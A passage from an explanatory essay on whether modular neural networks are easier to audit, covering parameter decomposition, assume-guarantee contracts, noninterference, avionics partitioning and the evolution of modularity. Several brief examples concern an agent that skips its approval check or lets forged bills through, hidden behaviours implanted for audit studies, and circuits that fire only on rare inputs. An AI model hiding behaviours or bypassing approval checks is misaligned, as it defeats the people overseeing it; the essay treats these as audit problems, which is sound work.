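An average over random removals can hide a serious failure. Suppose there are 20 unimportant components, and exactly one combination of removals makes an agent skip its approval check. An auditor who tried 1,000 of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the bad one, and the average damage would look negligible. But developers don't change their systems at random. Retraining might switch off the very components that interfere with some new goal, and a dishonest developer could search for the bad combination. An average is enough for someone who only wants to know how the network usually works, but an auditor who says that the other parts don't matter is making a claim about all the combinations.

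A description can pass even this standard without listing every part that matters. In the earlier example of a main part and its backup, a description that labels either one important would pass, even if it leaves out the other. It would fail only if it labelled both unimportant, because the search would then remove both.

### How much freedom the search should have

The search can be too strong. Networks often contain more circuits than neurons, and the inactive ones still add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random. Together they typically shift it by about 1 (0.01 × √10,000). But a search that removed all the negative ones would leave about 5,000 positive ones, which would shift the output by about 50. No description that left out the inactive circuits could pass such a test, even though such descriptions seem reasonable.

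Bushnaq and colleagues therefore restrict the search. It can weaken or remove components, but it can't amplify or reverse them or change the ones marked fully important. When they evaluate a decomposition, the search must also use the same removals for every text in a batch. In the example, the noise would have different signs on a different text, so the 5,000 remaining circuits would typically shift the output on that text by only about 0.7. But a real flaw in the decomposition would tend to show up on many texts. During training, to save computation, the search instead keeps its choices from one batch to the next and improves them in three small steps each time.

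These restrictions seem sensible for research, but they weaken what an auditor can conclude. A search for removals that do damage across a whole batch can easily miss one that causes trouble on a single rare input. The search also follows gradients, so it may not find the worst combination, and the worst damage it finds is only a lower bound on the worst possible damage. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring enough to cover the removals people would realistically make. That works for researchers who control their own experiments, but an auditor may not know what changes a developer will make.

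### How well the decomposition did

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 components, 9,972 of which were ever meaningfully used. On average, 205 of those (2.1%) mattered for any one token. The table shows the model's loss under different removals, with Δ left out in every case. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

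| What remains | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random partial removal of unimportant components | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The components together reproduce the model almost perfectly. Keeping only the important ones is much less accurate, although the reduced model usually generates similar text. The results are much worse when an adversarial search chooses which components to remove. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so removing only components that the method had marked as less than fully important could make the model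 far worse than guessing at random.

This decomposition fails the strict standard, so an auditor could not use it to certify that the unimportant components have no influence on an output. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is not as robust as they would like. Some of the damage may come from exploiting noise, but they think substantially more robustness is achievable.

The method did better on a different test of whether parts work independently. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with transcoders, which replace layers of neurons with simpler substitutes. Some transcoders trained to reproduce the model's final output raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when each received the original model's activations as input. The same transcoders raised it by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they had to work with each other's slightly wrong outputs. Transcoders trained with each other's errors failed on the original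 activations. The decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting. It was less accurate than the best transcoders in the setting those were trained for, but its parts depended much less on each other, which is what an auditor needs.

The boundaries between parts are also hard to locate. Most components in the attention layers spread over several heads, so an auditor who treated each head as a module would split them. When the decomposition was repeated with different random starts, it produced noticeably different components. The average similarity between the closest matches was 0.48 for the directions that components write to and 0.52 for those they read from, where 1 means identical and untrained components score about 0.13. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, two auditors would need some way to tell whether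 their different parts support the same conclusion.

### Decomposing only what matters for a claim

Most audits concern particular behaviours, so they may not need a full decomposition. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes a method that splits up only the weights that matter for a chosen set of inputs and leaves everything else in one large remainder. The method extracted the parts of the same four-layer model that process CSS, a language for styling web pages, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition.

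Another test used a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its word embeddings. The model had learned to complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", two standard abbreviations in Python code. The method found 248 components involved in these completions. Removing the components specific to one completion erased that completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged.

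Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the directions that two pairs of components write to. The altered model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", again with little effect on most other text. This is a more demanding causal test than removal, because it changes what a part does and the components weren't trained for such a change. They tried only these two pairs, so they didn't select the result from many attempts. But the phrases are short and memorised, so they are probably among the easiest things to isolate, and the model is tiny compared with current ones.

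The targeted method may be especially likely to miss backup mechanisms. If one of several redundant mechanisms is enough to reproduce the output, the others can go unnoticed in the large remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey add that nobody has yet solved this problem for full decompositions either.

Both versions also search for the worst removal, but not for the worst input. If no text in the data triggers a unit like t in the altered Network 1, removing its weights never changes an output on that data, so nothing leads the method to mark them as important. The weights must still be somewhere in the decomposition, because its pieces add up to the original weights. After a full decomposition, an auditor could look for them in Δ and among the components that were almost never important. The 67-million-parameter model has about 29,000 such components, most of them probably spare capacity. Bushnaq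 and colleagues did not test whether such a search would reveal a hidden behaviour.

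## When checking the parts checks the whole

Engineers needed to combine claims about parts that different people had checked long before anyone wanted to audit a neural network. Their main method, assume-guarantee reasoning, combines the modules' contracts, or conditional guarantees, into a proof about the whole system. The logic is simple, but it applies only under demanding conditions.

### A sensor and a controller

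Suppose a self-driving car has a sensor that estimates the distance to obstacles and a controller that applies the brakes. One auditor has shown that the sensor's error is at most 2 metres in daylight. Another has shown that the car never hits an obstacle as long as the error is at most 3 metres. Since 2 metres is within that limit, the car never hits an obstacle in daylight, but these results don't cover driving at night. Neither auditor had to look inside the other's module.

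In the notation of *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system that contains module M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The simplest rule for two modules is

if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

Here "true" means that nothing is assumed, and M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two modules running together. In the example, M₁ is the controller, M₂ is the sensor, A is "the error is at most 3 metres" and P is "no collision". The sensor's claim depends on daylight, so "daylight" replaces "true" in both places.

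*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that a version of this rule for communicating programs is sound and complete. Soundness means that true premises never lead to a false conclusion. Completeness means that whenever the conclusion is true, some A makes both premises true. Completeness is of limited help to an auditor because the proof uses M₂ itself as A. An auditor who needs a full description of the sensor to check the controller is no longer verifying the controller independently. The rule saves work only if a short assumption, such as a limit on the error, is enough.

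Contracts also tell an auditor what to recheck after a change:

| Change | Do the contracts still fit together? | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error rises to 2.5 metres | Yes | The sensor |
| Sensor error rises to 4 metres | No | The sensor, and the controller with errors of up to 4 metres |
| New controller, same contract | Yes | The controller |
| Car drives at night | No | The sensor at night |

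With a sensor error of 4 metres, the car may still be safe, since the controller might cope with larger errors than anyone has tested. But its safety is unproven until someone shows that the controller can cope or improves the sensor. A third module that only needs the error to stay below 5 metres would not need rechecking.

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard condition, called refinement, for a safe replacement. The new contract must assume no more than the old one and guarantee no less. For example, a sensor accurate to 1 metre in daylight and at dusk can replace a less accurate one that needs daylight. A sensor accurate to 1 metre only in bright sunshine cannot, despite its better accuracy, because it assumes more light than the old one.

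Checking parts separately can take far fewer runs than checking the whole system. Suppose a system has ten parts with no memory, and each reads its own ten bits. Checking one part on every possible input takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, so checking all ten takes 10,240. Checking the whole system on every joint input would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs, or about 40 trillion years at a billion runs a second. The auditor also has to confirm that the guarantees match the assumptions, but this usually takes little computation by comparison. The reduction comes entirely from limits on what each part can read. If each part could read all 100 bits, checking just one would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs.

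### Assumptions that run in a circle

Checking the sensor in the example requires no assumptions about the controller. But two modules often rely on each other, and then checking each one on the assumption that the other works may not show that the whole system works.

Suppose that the planner in the bill-paying agent lists a bill as approved if the checker accepts it, and that the checker accepts a bill if the planner lists it. Write x = 1 if the planner lists a forged bill and y = 1 if the checker accepts it. Then

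x := y
y := x

An auditor can correctly show that the planner lists no forged bills if the checker accepts none, and that the checker accepts none if the planner lists none. Together, these results don't prove that no forged bill gets through, because both also hold when the same forged bill is on both lists. If a forged bill ever gets onto both lists, each module will keep it there because the other does.

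One way out is to use time. If each module relies only on what the other did at the previous step, the equations become

x at step t + 1 := y at step t
y at step t + 1 := x at step t

If both are 0 at the start, both are 0 at step 1, and therefore at step 2, and so on. The auditor has to check the starting state, which the circular argument left out. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) warned that circular assume-guarantee arguments can be unsound. He recommended a rule by Kenneth McMillan, whose soundness he had confirmed with proof-checking software.

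### Channels outside the interface

Now suppose the car's sensor and controller share a processor. In a crowded street the sensor needs more computing time, and the controller's braking command comes 0.2 seconds late. At 20 metres per second, the car travels an extra 4 metres and hits something. The sensor's error never exceeded 2 metres, and the controller passed every test when it ran alone on the processor.

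The fault lies in an unwritten assumption, not in the inference rule. The controller's claim depended on its commands taking effect on time, and the sensor could prevent this through a channel that was not in the interface.

In Rushby's example, the normal interfaces between Concorde's tyres and the rest of the aircraft involved the load on the wheels and the heat from the tyres after take-off, but a disintegrating tyre could also pierce the fuel tanks in the wings. The same tyre might be harmless on another aircraft, so nobody could discover the danger by studying tyres alone. Rushby concluded that certifying parts separately is infeasible in its most general form, and looked for a narrower version that would work for software.

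What an auditor would like is a proof that no hidden channel exists. Computer security has a precise version of this, noninterference, which goes back to Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. As SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, describes it, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence the outputs that the other later sees. If w is any sequence of actions, H is the part that should have no influence, and L is the part that needs protection, the condition is

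output to L after w = output to L after w with all of H's actions deleted

For example, let w be "the planner writes a note, the manager approves bill 7, the checker gives its verdict". Deleting the planner's note must leave the verdict unchanged. Since this must hold for every sequence, it rules out even channels that open only in rare circumstances, such as the unit t that adds h1's excess to yB in the altered Network 1. Noninterference is stricter than causal modularity. If the checker reads the planner's notes, someone can rewrite the notes without changing how the checker works, but the verdict may still change.

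Parts that have to cooperate can't fully satisfy this condition. For example, the payer must respond to the planner. A contract therefore limits what the permitted signals may do, and a noninterference proof shows that there are no others.

### How aircraft computers keep programs apart

Aviation has more experience with this than almost any other field. Traditionally, each aircraft function, such as the autopilot, had its own computer, which was expensive but stopped most faults from spreading. Newer aircraft run several functions on shared computers, which gives faults new ways to spread. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) mentions the loss of the Phobos I spacecraft, where a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

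The remedy is partitioning, which uses hardware and a small amount of trusted software to keep programs apart. Rushby proposed that a shared computer should stop faults from spreading as effectively as separate computers connected by dedicated lines would. A program must not be able to alter another program's code or private data, or command its devices. It also must not be able to affect how quickly or regularly another program gets access to shared resources. The late braking command would violate this timing condition even if the sensor never accessed the controller's memory.

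The protection has to come from outside the programs, because a faulty program may not stay within its own boundaries. Usually a hardware memory management unit checks every attempt to read or write memory. DiVito (1998) borrowed techniques from computer security to build a formal model of partitioning and tried it on three candidate designs.

Partitioning also lets engineers check minor programs to a lower standard than critical ones. Without it, a fault in a minor program could make a critical one fail, so engineers would have to check both to the higher standard. The added work would discourage them from including useful extras such as continuous self-tests.

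Even perfect partitioning doesn't stop a module from sending bad data through its permitted interface, so Rushby argued that aircraft contracts must cover failures as well as normal operation. The car's sensor might have a normal guarantee of 2 metres and a weaker one that it will report a dirty lens within a second. The controller might guarantee to brake gently to a stop whenever it receives that report. The auditor has to show that one failure does not set off worse ones. Rushby's method is to rank failures by severity and show that a module's behaviour is no worse than level i if its own faults and its neighbours' failures are no worse than level i.

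### What aviation regulators accept

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft, published *Use of Multi-Core Processors* in 2024. It describes one acceptable way to meet the regulations when using chips that run several programs at once. It warns that these programs can interfere with each other through shared memory and internal connections, even when no data passes between them. Such a route is called an interference channel.

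Developers may check each program separately if they have verified that their platform robustly separates both resources and time. Otherwise, they may check a program separately only if the design prevents interference or they have mitigated it. They should test all the other programs together, on the actual chip and in the final configuration. For some less critical systems, developers may skip the search for interference channels, but they are then not allowed to check the programs separately.

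The European regulator takes a similar view. EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) describes a "composable" system as one where adding a program does not invalidate what engineers have already verified about the others. Each hardware or software module comes with a usage domain, an exhaustive list of the conditions under which its guarantees hold. This is the assumption half of a contract. EASA will give credit for earlier work on a component in three situations:

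| Source of the credit | Evidence that EASA accepts |
|---|---|
| Earlier steps in the same project | Records of the applicant's reviews, including final review reports |
| A previously approved aircraft | The earlier evidence, plus the applicant's review of it |
| A component with its own EASA authorisation | The authorisation, plus a table of the evidence behind the credit |

In every case, the applicant must still show that the component suits its function, interfaces and usage domain in the new aircraft. EASA does not issue letters of acceptance for software parts. After a change, the applicant must analyse which earlier findings the change affects and redo the relevant checks. So even in a field with decades of practice, separate checks reduce the work of examining the whole system but don't replace that examination.

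Some of this applies directly to AI. If the planner, checker and payer are separate programs, a developer can run them in separate partitions and an auditor can inspect the mechanism that separates them. But the parts inside a single transformer all write to the residual stream, and no hardware restricts which of them can read what. An auditor would have to show from the weights that a channel between two parts is closed, or settle for evidence that it has little effect.

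### A contract for splitting up a network

In April 2026, researchers proposed a formal test of whether a trained classifier can be split into parts. They made one part for each class by copying the network and removing half of its units, chosen separately for that class. They left the remaining weights unchanged. Each part scored an input for its own class, and the highest score determined the prediction.

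The researchers called their conditions a contract, though it compares the split network with the original and does not describe what each part assumes and guarantees. The conditions and the thresholds they used were:

- The split network may disagree with the original on at most 10% of close calls, meaning the 20% of inputs for which the original's two highest scores are nearest to each other.
- The overlap between any two parts may be at most 0.5, where overlap is the number of units in both divided by the number in either.
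- Each part must leave out at least 30% of the units.

The parts must agree with the original network and also be separate from one another. One standard pruning method disagreed with the original on only 1% of close calls, but its parts had an overlap of 0.99, meaning it had kept almost the same network for every class.

| Network and task | Disagreement on close calls | Largest overlap | Result |
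|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry | 5.2% | 0.36 | Passed |
| BERT-small, 4 kinds of news article | 21.3% | 0.40 | Failed |
| ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, small photographs | Above 10% | Below 0.5 | Failed |

The researchers concluded that language transformers are much easier to split than vision models. They suggested that vision models spread the information about each class over many shared features, so separating the parts destroys some of it. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. One of the two language tasks failed, both vision models used the same set of photographs, and BERT-small is a small text classifier that has little in common with a current chatbot. The researchers caution that the two language tasks differ in too many ways for them to explain why only one passed.

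The overlap threshold is also easy to meet. Two randomly chosen halves of a network would share about a quarter of all units and together contain about three quarters, giving an overlap of 1/3. In the successful split, the two most similar parts had an overlap of 0.36, slightly more than random halves would have, and shared about 53% of their units.

The results for single parts matter even more to an auditor. The median part disagreed with the original on 6.75% of close calls, but the worst disagreed on 50.7%. The network as a whole still passed because other parts compensated. An auditor of the worst part would learn little about how the original network handles close calls for that part's class.

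The paper does not report measurements of whether splitting a network reduces the computation needed to verify it. It predicts that this computation would depend on the size of a part instead of the whole network, but leaves testing this to future work. Fourteen half-sized parts contain seven times as many units as the original. If computation were proportional to size, verifying all the parts would take seven times as much computation as verifying the original. Splitting would help only if computation rose much faster than size, as it can when an exact method has to consider many combinations of active and inactive neurons. A proof about the split network would apply to the original only where the two produce the same outputs, though the developer could avoid this limit by deploying the split version.

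### Treating a whole network as one module

Most other recent work avoids this problem by treating the whole network as one module in a larger machine, which makes the boundary obvious. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses a language called Vehicle to state what the network must do. From that single statement, Vehicle can produce both a query for software that analyses neural networks and a matching assumption for a proof assistant, which checks the argument about the rest of the machine. This is assume-guarantee reasoning with a different tool for each premise. The approach is very new, and the paper identifies only one earlier attempt to verify such systems this way.

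A proof about a neural network requires a mathematical description of the network's inputs. That is feasible if the inputs are a speed and a distance, but nobody has a formula that separates photographs taken in daylight from all others. Claims about systems that use cameras therefore usually rest on samples and come with probabilities. *ScenicProver* (2025) includes probabilities in its contracts by calculating how likely a run of the system is to satisfy "if assumption A holds, then guarantee G holds".

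A contract can have a high probability of holding just because its assumption is rarely true. Suppose that 90% of a car's trips are at night and that its sensor's error exceeds 2 metres on half of the daylight trips. The contract "if it is daylight, the error is at most 2 metres" holds on every night trip, because its assumption is false, and on half of the daylight trips, so its probability is 95%. An auditor would want the probability that the error is at most 2 metres given that it is daylight, which is 50%.

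The chance that at least one part fails can also grow as parts are added. If ten parts each break their contract in at most 1% of the complete system's runs, the chance that at least one does so can be as high as 10%. Adding the individual chances never understates the risk, even when failures tend to happen together, but each chance must be estimated under the conditions the part faces in the complete system. A new sensor, for example, can change those conditions for the controller.

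*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) deals with the uncertain cases while the robot is running. A verifier does the slow analysis once, before deployment, dividing one module's possible inputs into a region where the module provably meets its safety properties and a region where this is unproven. In the proven region, the robot carries out the module's action. Elsewhere, a small program called a shield checks the action and replaces it with a certified safe one if necessary. This design suits auditors because they can examine the proof and the shield without understanding everything the module might do. But it needs a definition of an unsafe action that a small program can test.

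### Verifying parts of a transformer

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) modifies a language model the size of GPT-2 to make it easier to analyse, removing a rescaling step and replacing some attention heads with short programs. It then verifies a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, over a stated set of 1,280 prompts. The modifications are worth making to get something an auditor can check, provided that the modified model is the one people use. Verifying whole language models is outside the paper's scope, and 1,280 prompts are few enough to test by running the model on each one. Formal methods can offer more when a claim covers infinitely many cases. The paper also covers a claim of this kind, that a decision stays the same under every small disturbance of the activity at a chosen point inside the network.

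*BlockCert* (2025) extracts a description of a transformer block (a group of layers) from its activity on a set of prompts, and attaches a certificate that a small program can check. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, where software arrives with a proof that it is safe to run, so the recipient doesn't have to trust its producer. Auditors need a similar way to check a system without trusting its producer. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) likewise recommends that the designers of each verification tool include a formal specification, and ideally a proof certificate, in its interface.

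Still, approximate claims about blocks can combine badly. Suppose that the description of each block is accurate to within ε, and that each block can multiply any error in its input by up to L. After n blocks, the total error can be as large as

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.001 and ten blocks, this is 0.01 if L = 1 but 1.023 if L = 2. The description of the whole network could therefore be useless even if every local certificate were correct. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) raises the same concern about kernels, the small programs that do a network's arithmetic on a chip. Two kernels that each meet their own contract might not meet both contracts when combined, partly because the combination can amplify errors. The paper lists a theory of how such contracts combine as an open problem.

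### Claims that nobody can divide up

All these methods start from a property that someone has written down exactly. "The agent never pays a bill without a manager's approval" is a good candidate, because it concerns an action at a known boundary, and an auditor can say what the component that checks for approval and the component that pays must each do. Honesty is much harder to specify. A model is dishonest if it asserts something it takes to be false, but there is no agreed definition, in terms of activations, of what a model takes to be false, so nobody can say what a particular attention head would have to guarantee for the model to be honest. This seems to me the most serious obstacle, since many of the properties people most want to audit also lack an exact definition.

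Even a precise contract can be misinterpreted when one module passes information to another. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats interfaces, and the steps that translate information between modules, as things to verify alongside the contracts. If the sensor's "2 metres" is an average error and the controller needs a maximum, the proof fails even though the numbers match. In an AI agent, the planner and the checker might both label a bill "approved", where one label means that a manager has seen it and the other means that a manager has agreed to pay it.

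Parts that are each safe by their own standards can also cause harm together if the standards leave out some effect of the combination.

Contracts don't cover inputs outside the assumed range. A shield can help when a program can recognise such inputs, such as a speed above some limit. Recognising them is harder with language, where an attacker can search for an unusual prompt the auditor never considered. If the contract assumes only "prompts like those in the test set", nobody can reliably tell whether a new prompt meets that assumption.

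### What AI-written proofs would change

AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer checks line by line. This makes assume-guarantee reasoning more practical, because an auditor can accept a proof from an untrusted source as long as the checking program and the statement of the theorem are correct. AI-written proofs could remove much of the effort that made formal verification too expensive for ordinary software.

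AI could also supply many of the intermediate contracts. In the rule for two modules, it doesn't matter who proposes the assumption A, because a poor choice only makes one of the premises impossible to prove. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* already uses a learning algorithm to search for suitable assumptions. People would then only have to state the property P of the whole system and describe its environment. For a large network, however, there may be no A much simpler than the module it describes.

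A proof checker cannot check whether P is the property the auditor cares about. A developer could prove that an agent pays only "approved" bills while defining every bill as approved. Contradictory assumptions are another danger. If a controller's contract assumes an error both below 3 metres and above 4, the controller satisfies the contract whatever it does, because the assumption is never true. Auditors can guard against this by asking for at least one realistic case that meets all the assumptions, but they still have to read the definitions. Better provers do not help with auditing honesty until someone writes down a suitable P.

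### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare audits of modular and non-modular versions of the same model. In the nearest work, AuditBench compared auditing tools and ways of implanting hidden behaviours, and the studies of sparse transformers compared circuit sizes. Neither tested whether modular models are easier to audit.

Such an experiment looks feasible on small models. Researchers could train pairs of models with similar abilities and the same hidden behaviour, one modular and one not, and give auditors equal time with each. They should include models without hidden behaviour to count false alarms as well as successes. They should also change one part of each model afterwards and measure how much of the audit has to be repeated, because contracts may save the most work there.

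## How evolution produces modular organisms

Running that experiment would require a way to make modular models. Evolution has produced modular organisms without a designer. Animals, for example, have separate hearts and livers rather than one organ that does both jobs. Yet when researchers simulate evolution on a computer and select only for performance, they usually get tangled networks. Biologists have proposed several explanations of what these simulations lack, and some suggest methods that AI developers could try.

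### What biologists mean by a module

In *The road to modularity*, Wagner, Pavlicev and Cheverud distinguish functional, developmental and variational modules. A functional module is a set of features that act together to perform one physiological function. A developmental module is either a part of an embryo that takes shape largely on its own or a self-contained chain of signals that guides development. A variational module is a set of traits that vary together but relatively independently of other traits.

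Parts of the same functional module can belong to different variational modules. The upper and lower jaws work together in chewing, so they belong to one functional module. But if separate genes set their lengths, a mutation can lengthen one jaw alone, so they belong to two variational modules.

To explain how random mutations can improve something as complicated as an animal, Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Perspective*, looked at which genes affect which traits. They called the pattern modular if most genes mainly affect traits that serve a single function. Their diagram, which *Coming to Grips with Evolvability* reproduces, has six genes and two groups of traits. Each gene mainly affects one group, so a mutation that improves one group does little damage to the other.

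Variational modularity is a causal notion, because it concerns what happens when a gene changes. In a neural network, the closest counterpart to a mutation is a change to a weight, and the outputs correspond to traits. With the inputs (3, 3, 1, 1), Networks 1 and 2 both give yA = 6 and yB = 2. Raising the weight from x1 to h1 in Network 1 by 10% gives yA = 6.3 and leaves yB at 2. Raising the weight from x1 to g1 in Network 2 by 10% gives yA = 6.15 and yB = 2.15. So Network 2 is not variationally modular, even though overriding the right direction in its hidden layer changes only one output. A researcher can choose which directions to override, but a mutation can occur in any gene.

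Retraining changes a model's weights, so this property would limit how much an auditor has to re-examine after an update.

Biologists often look for variational modules by measuring which traits are correlated. Mitteroecker (2009), in *The developmental basis of variational modularity*, warns that this does not reveal how genes affect traits. Suppose that two genes, with effects a and b, both influence a bird's beak and its wings:

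beak length = beak width = a + b
wing length = wing width = a − b

If a and b vary independently and by the same amount, the two beak measurements are perfectly correlated, and the covariance between beak and wing is var(a) − var(b) = 0. The beak and wing therefore look like separate modules, but every mutation to either gene changes both the beak and the wing. This is the same mixing as in Network 2, and we can't detect it by observation alone for the same reason.

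Altenberg (2005), in *Modularity in Evolution*, traces a gene's effects through variables that "screen off" the gene. Given the value of such a variable, the gene makes no further difference. An auditor would call a full set of these variables a complete interface. Altenberg also argues that modularity doesn't help evolution by itself, because the available variation has to match what selection favours. If larger animals do better, one gene that enlarges every part may be more useful than ten modules that each need their own mutation.

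When modularity helps, it mostly helps with future changes, but natural selection acts on how well organisms do now. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* divides the proposed explanations for how it evolved into those in which modularity has some direct advantage and those in which it is a side effect.

### Goals that change but share subgoals

In *On the Origin of Modular Variation* (2002), Lipson, Pollack and Suh used simple simulations to suggest that modules arise in response to a changing environment. The separation between modules grew with the logarithm of the rate of change, so going from 1 change to 10 in a given period would increase the separation about as much as going from 10 to 100.

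Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, proposed that the kind of change matters. They evolved circuits of logic gates with four inputs and kept switching between two goals:

Goal 1: (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)
Goal 2: (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Both goals need the same two XORs and differ only in how they combine them. Circuits that evolved under a fixed goal were non-modular. When the goal switched repeatedly, the circuits evolved a module for each XOR and adapted quickly after each switch by rewiring the connections between the modules.

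In another experiment, Kashtan and Alon used small neural networks with an artificial retina four pixels wide and two high. The networks had to indicate whether target patterns appeared on both the left and the right or, after the goal switched, on at least one side. Kashtan and Alon again reported modular networks only when the goal kept switching.

They measured modularity with a version of Q, so the higher scores show that the connections formed clusters. The quick rewiring is better evidence that the clusters could work in new combinations, although it was only observed for combinations the networks had already been exposed to.

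Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, replaced the circuits with a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A small example shows how such a model can work. Let four numbers turn two inputs into two outputs:

output 1 = a × input 1 + b × input 2
output 2 = c × input 1 + d × input 2

Suppose one goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). This requires a + b = 1 and c + d = 1. Infinitely many choices satisfy this, and nearly all of them mix the inputs. The second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), which requires a − b = 1 and c − d = −1. Only a = d = 1 and b = c = 0 meets both goals. A population that starts with all four numbers at 0.5 meets the first goal, and the smallest change that meets the second produces this solution. Each output then depends on only one input, and later switches between the goals require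 no change.

The logic circuits are a harder case, because no single circuit can meet both goals. A modular circuit has an advantage only because it needs fewer mutations each time the goal changes.

This effect may be fragile. In 2022, researchers tried to replicate the retina experiment and got non-modular networks under both fixed and switching goals, across many mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods. They had simplified how parents were chosen and had not yet tried the logic circuits. They suspected that switching between the same two goals might favour networks tuned to that switch, and suggested drawing goals from a large set without ever repeating one. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* also found no increase in modularity from alternating targets, in a model of hosts and parasites. However, in *The evolutionary origins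 of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) did get modular networks by switching goals on a very similar retina task, though the effect was weaker when the switches were rare.

If the replicators are right about tuning, auditors can't conclude that a network has independent parts just because it adapts quickly to one familiar change.

The evidence from nature is disputed too. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* found that bacteria from more changeable habitats tended to have more modular networks of chemical reactions. Takemoto (2013) repeated the analysis with more complete data on these reactions and could not confirm the link. It is also unclear how often natural environments change while the subgoals stay the same.

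### A charge for connections

Clune and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that modularity might be a side effect of selection for less wiring. Connections between neurons take material to build and energy to run, so organisms with fewer and shorter connections have an immediate advantage.

The researchers evolved small networks on the retina task, with the fixed goal of reporting whether both sides contained a target pattern. In each generation, the fitter of 1,000 networks left more offspring, with random changes to their connections. Some populations evolved for performance alone. In others, selection also favoured networks with a lower sum of squared connection lengths, but this criterion applied only 25% of the time, since performance presumably matters more in nature. They ran each version 50 times, for 25,000 generations each time.

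| Median or share of runs | Performance alone | With a connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Units that perfectly answer each half of the task | 0% | 39% |
| Patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

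The figures for adaptation come from additional runs that started with perfect networks. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length had similar effects.

To see why selecting for performance alone did not produce modularity, Clune and colleagues searched for high-performing networks at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly at almost every combination, whether modular or not. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, those with lower costs tended to be more modular. Selecting only for performance therefore does not move a non-modular population toward modularity, but adding a connection cost does.

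Making deletions more common did not have the same effect. The networks neither lost connections nor became modular even when mutations were ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one, so selection had to favour networks with less wiring.

The table mixes several kinds of modularity. Q measures graph-structural modularity. The units that answer each half are evidence of functional modularity, but only of the weaker kind, because their activity matches the right answer and nobody removed them to see what broke. The speed of adaptation comes closest to measuring variational modularity. But the networks evolved with a penalty on connections also had fewer units and connections to adjust. Clune and colleagues think this may explain their better performance, and it could also explain some of their faster adaptation. A more direct test of variational modularity would be to mutate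 weights in the left-hand group and count how often the answer for the right-hand side changes.

Two results give good reason not to rely on Q here. The connection cost also raised Q on the task of reporting whether any four pixels were on, which has no natural halves. Béna and Goodman's hand-built modules were only weakly specialised at almost the same Q as the median in the table, though on a different task.

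### How much of the score is sparseness

A connection cost makes networks sparse, and sparse networks tend to have a higher Q even if their connections are random. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, generated 3,000 random networks with 10 nodes and 20 connections, and another 3,000 with 10 nodes and 50 connections. Under the best grouping of nodes, Q averaged 0.278 in the sparse networks and 0.135 in the dense ones. A connection cost could therefore raise Q substantially without organising the connections into modules.

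Espinosa-Soto corrected for this by comparing each network with 1,000 shuffled versions that kept the number of connections at each node:

corrected score = (Q − average Q of the shuffled versions) / (standard deviation of their Q)

The correction makes a large difference to real networks. A gene network that controls the final development of certain immune cells has a Q of 0.381, and one that maintains stem cells in thale cress roots has a Q of 0.384. But their shuffled versions average 0.366 and 0.205, respectively, which gives corrected scores of about 0.4 and 4.6. Only the root network is much more modular than expected from its number of connections.

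These were two of 12 networks that Espinosa-Soto took from published models of development in plants and animals. All 12 had positive corrected scores. If positive and negative scores were equally likely, the probability of this would be 0.5¹², or about 1 in 4,000. So sparseness alone probably does not explain why such networks are modular. However, these were networks that other researchers had chosen to model, so they may not be typical.

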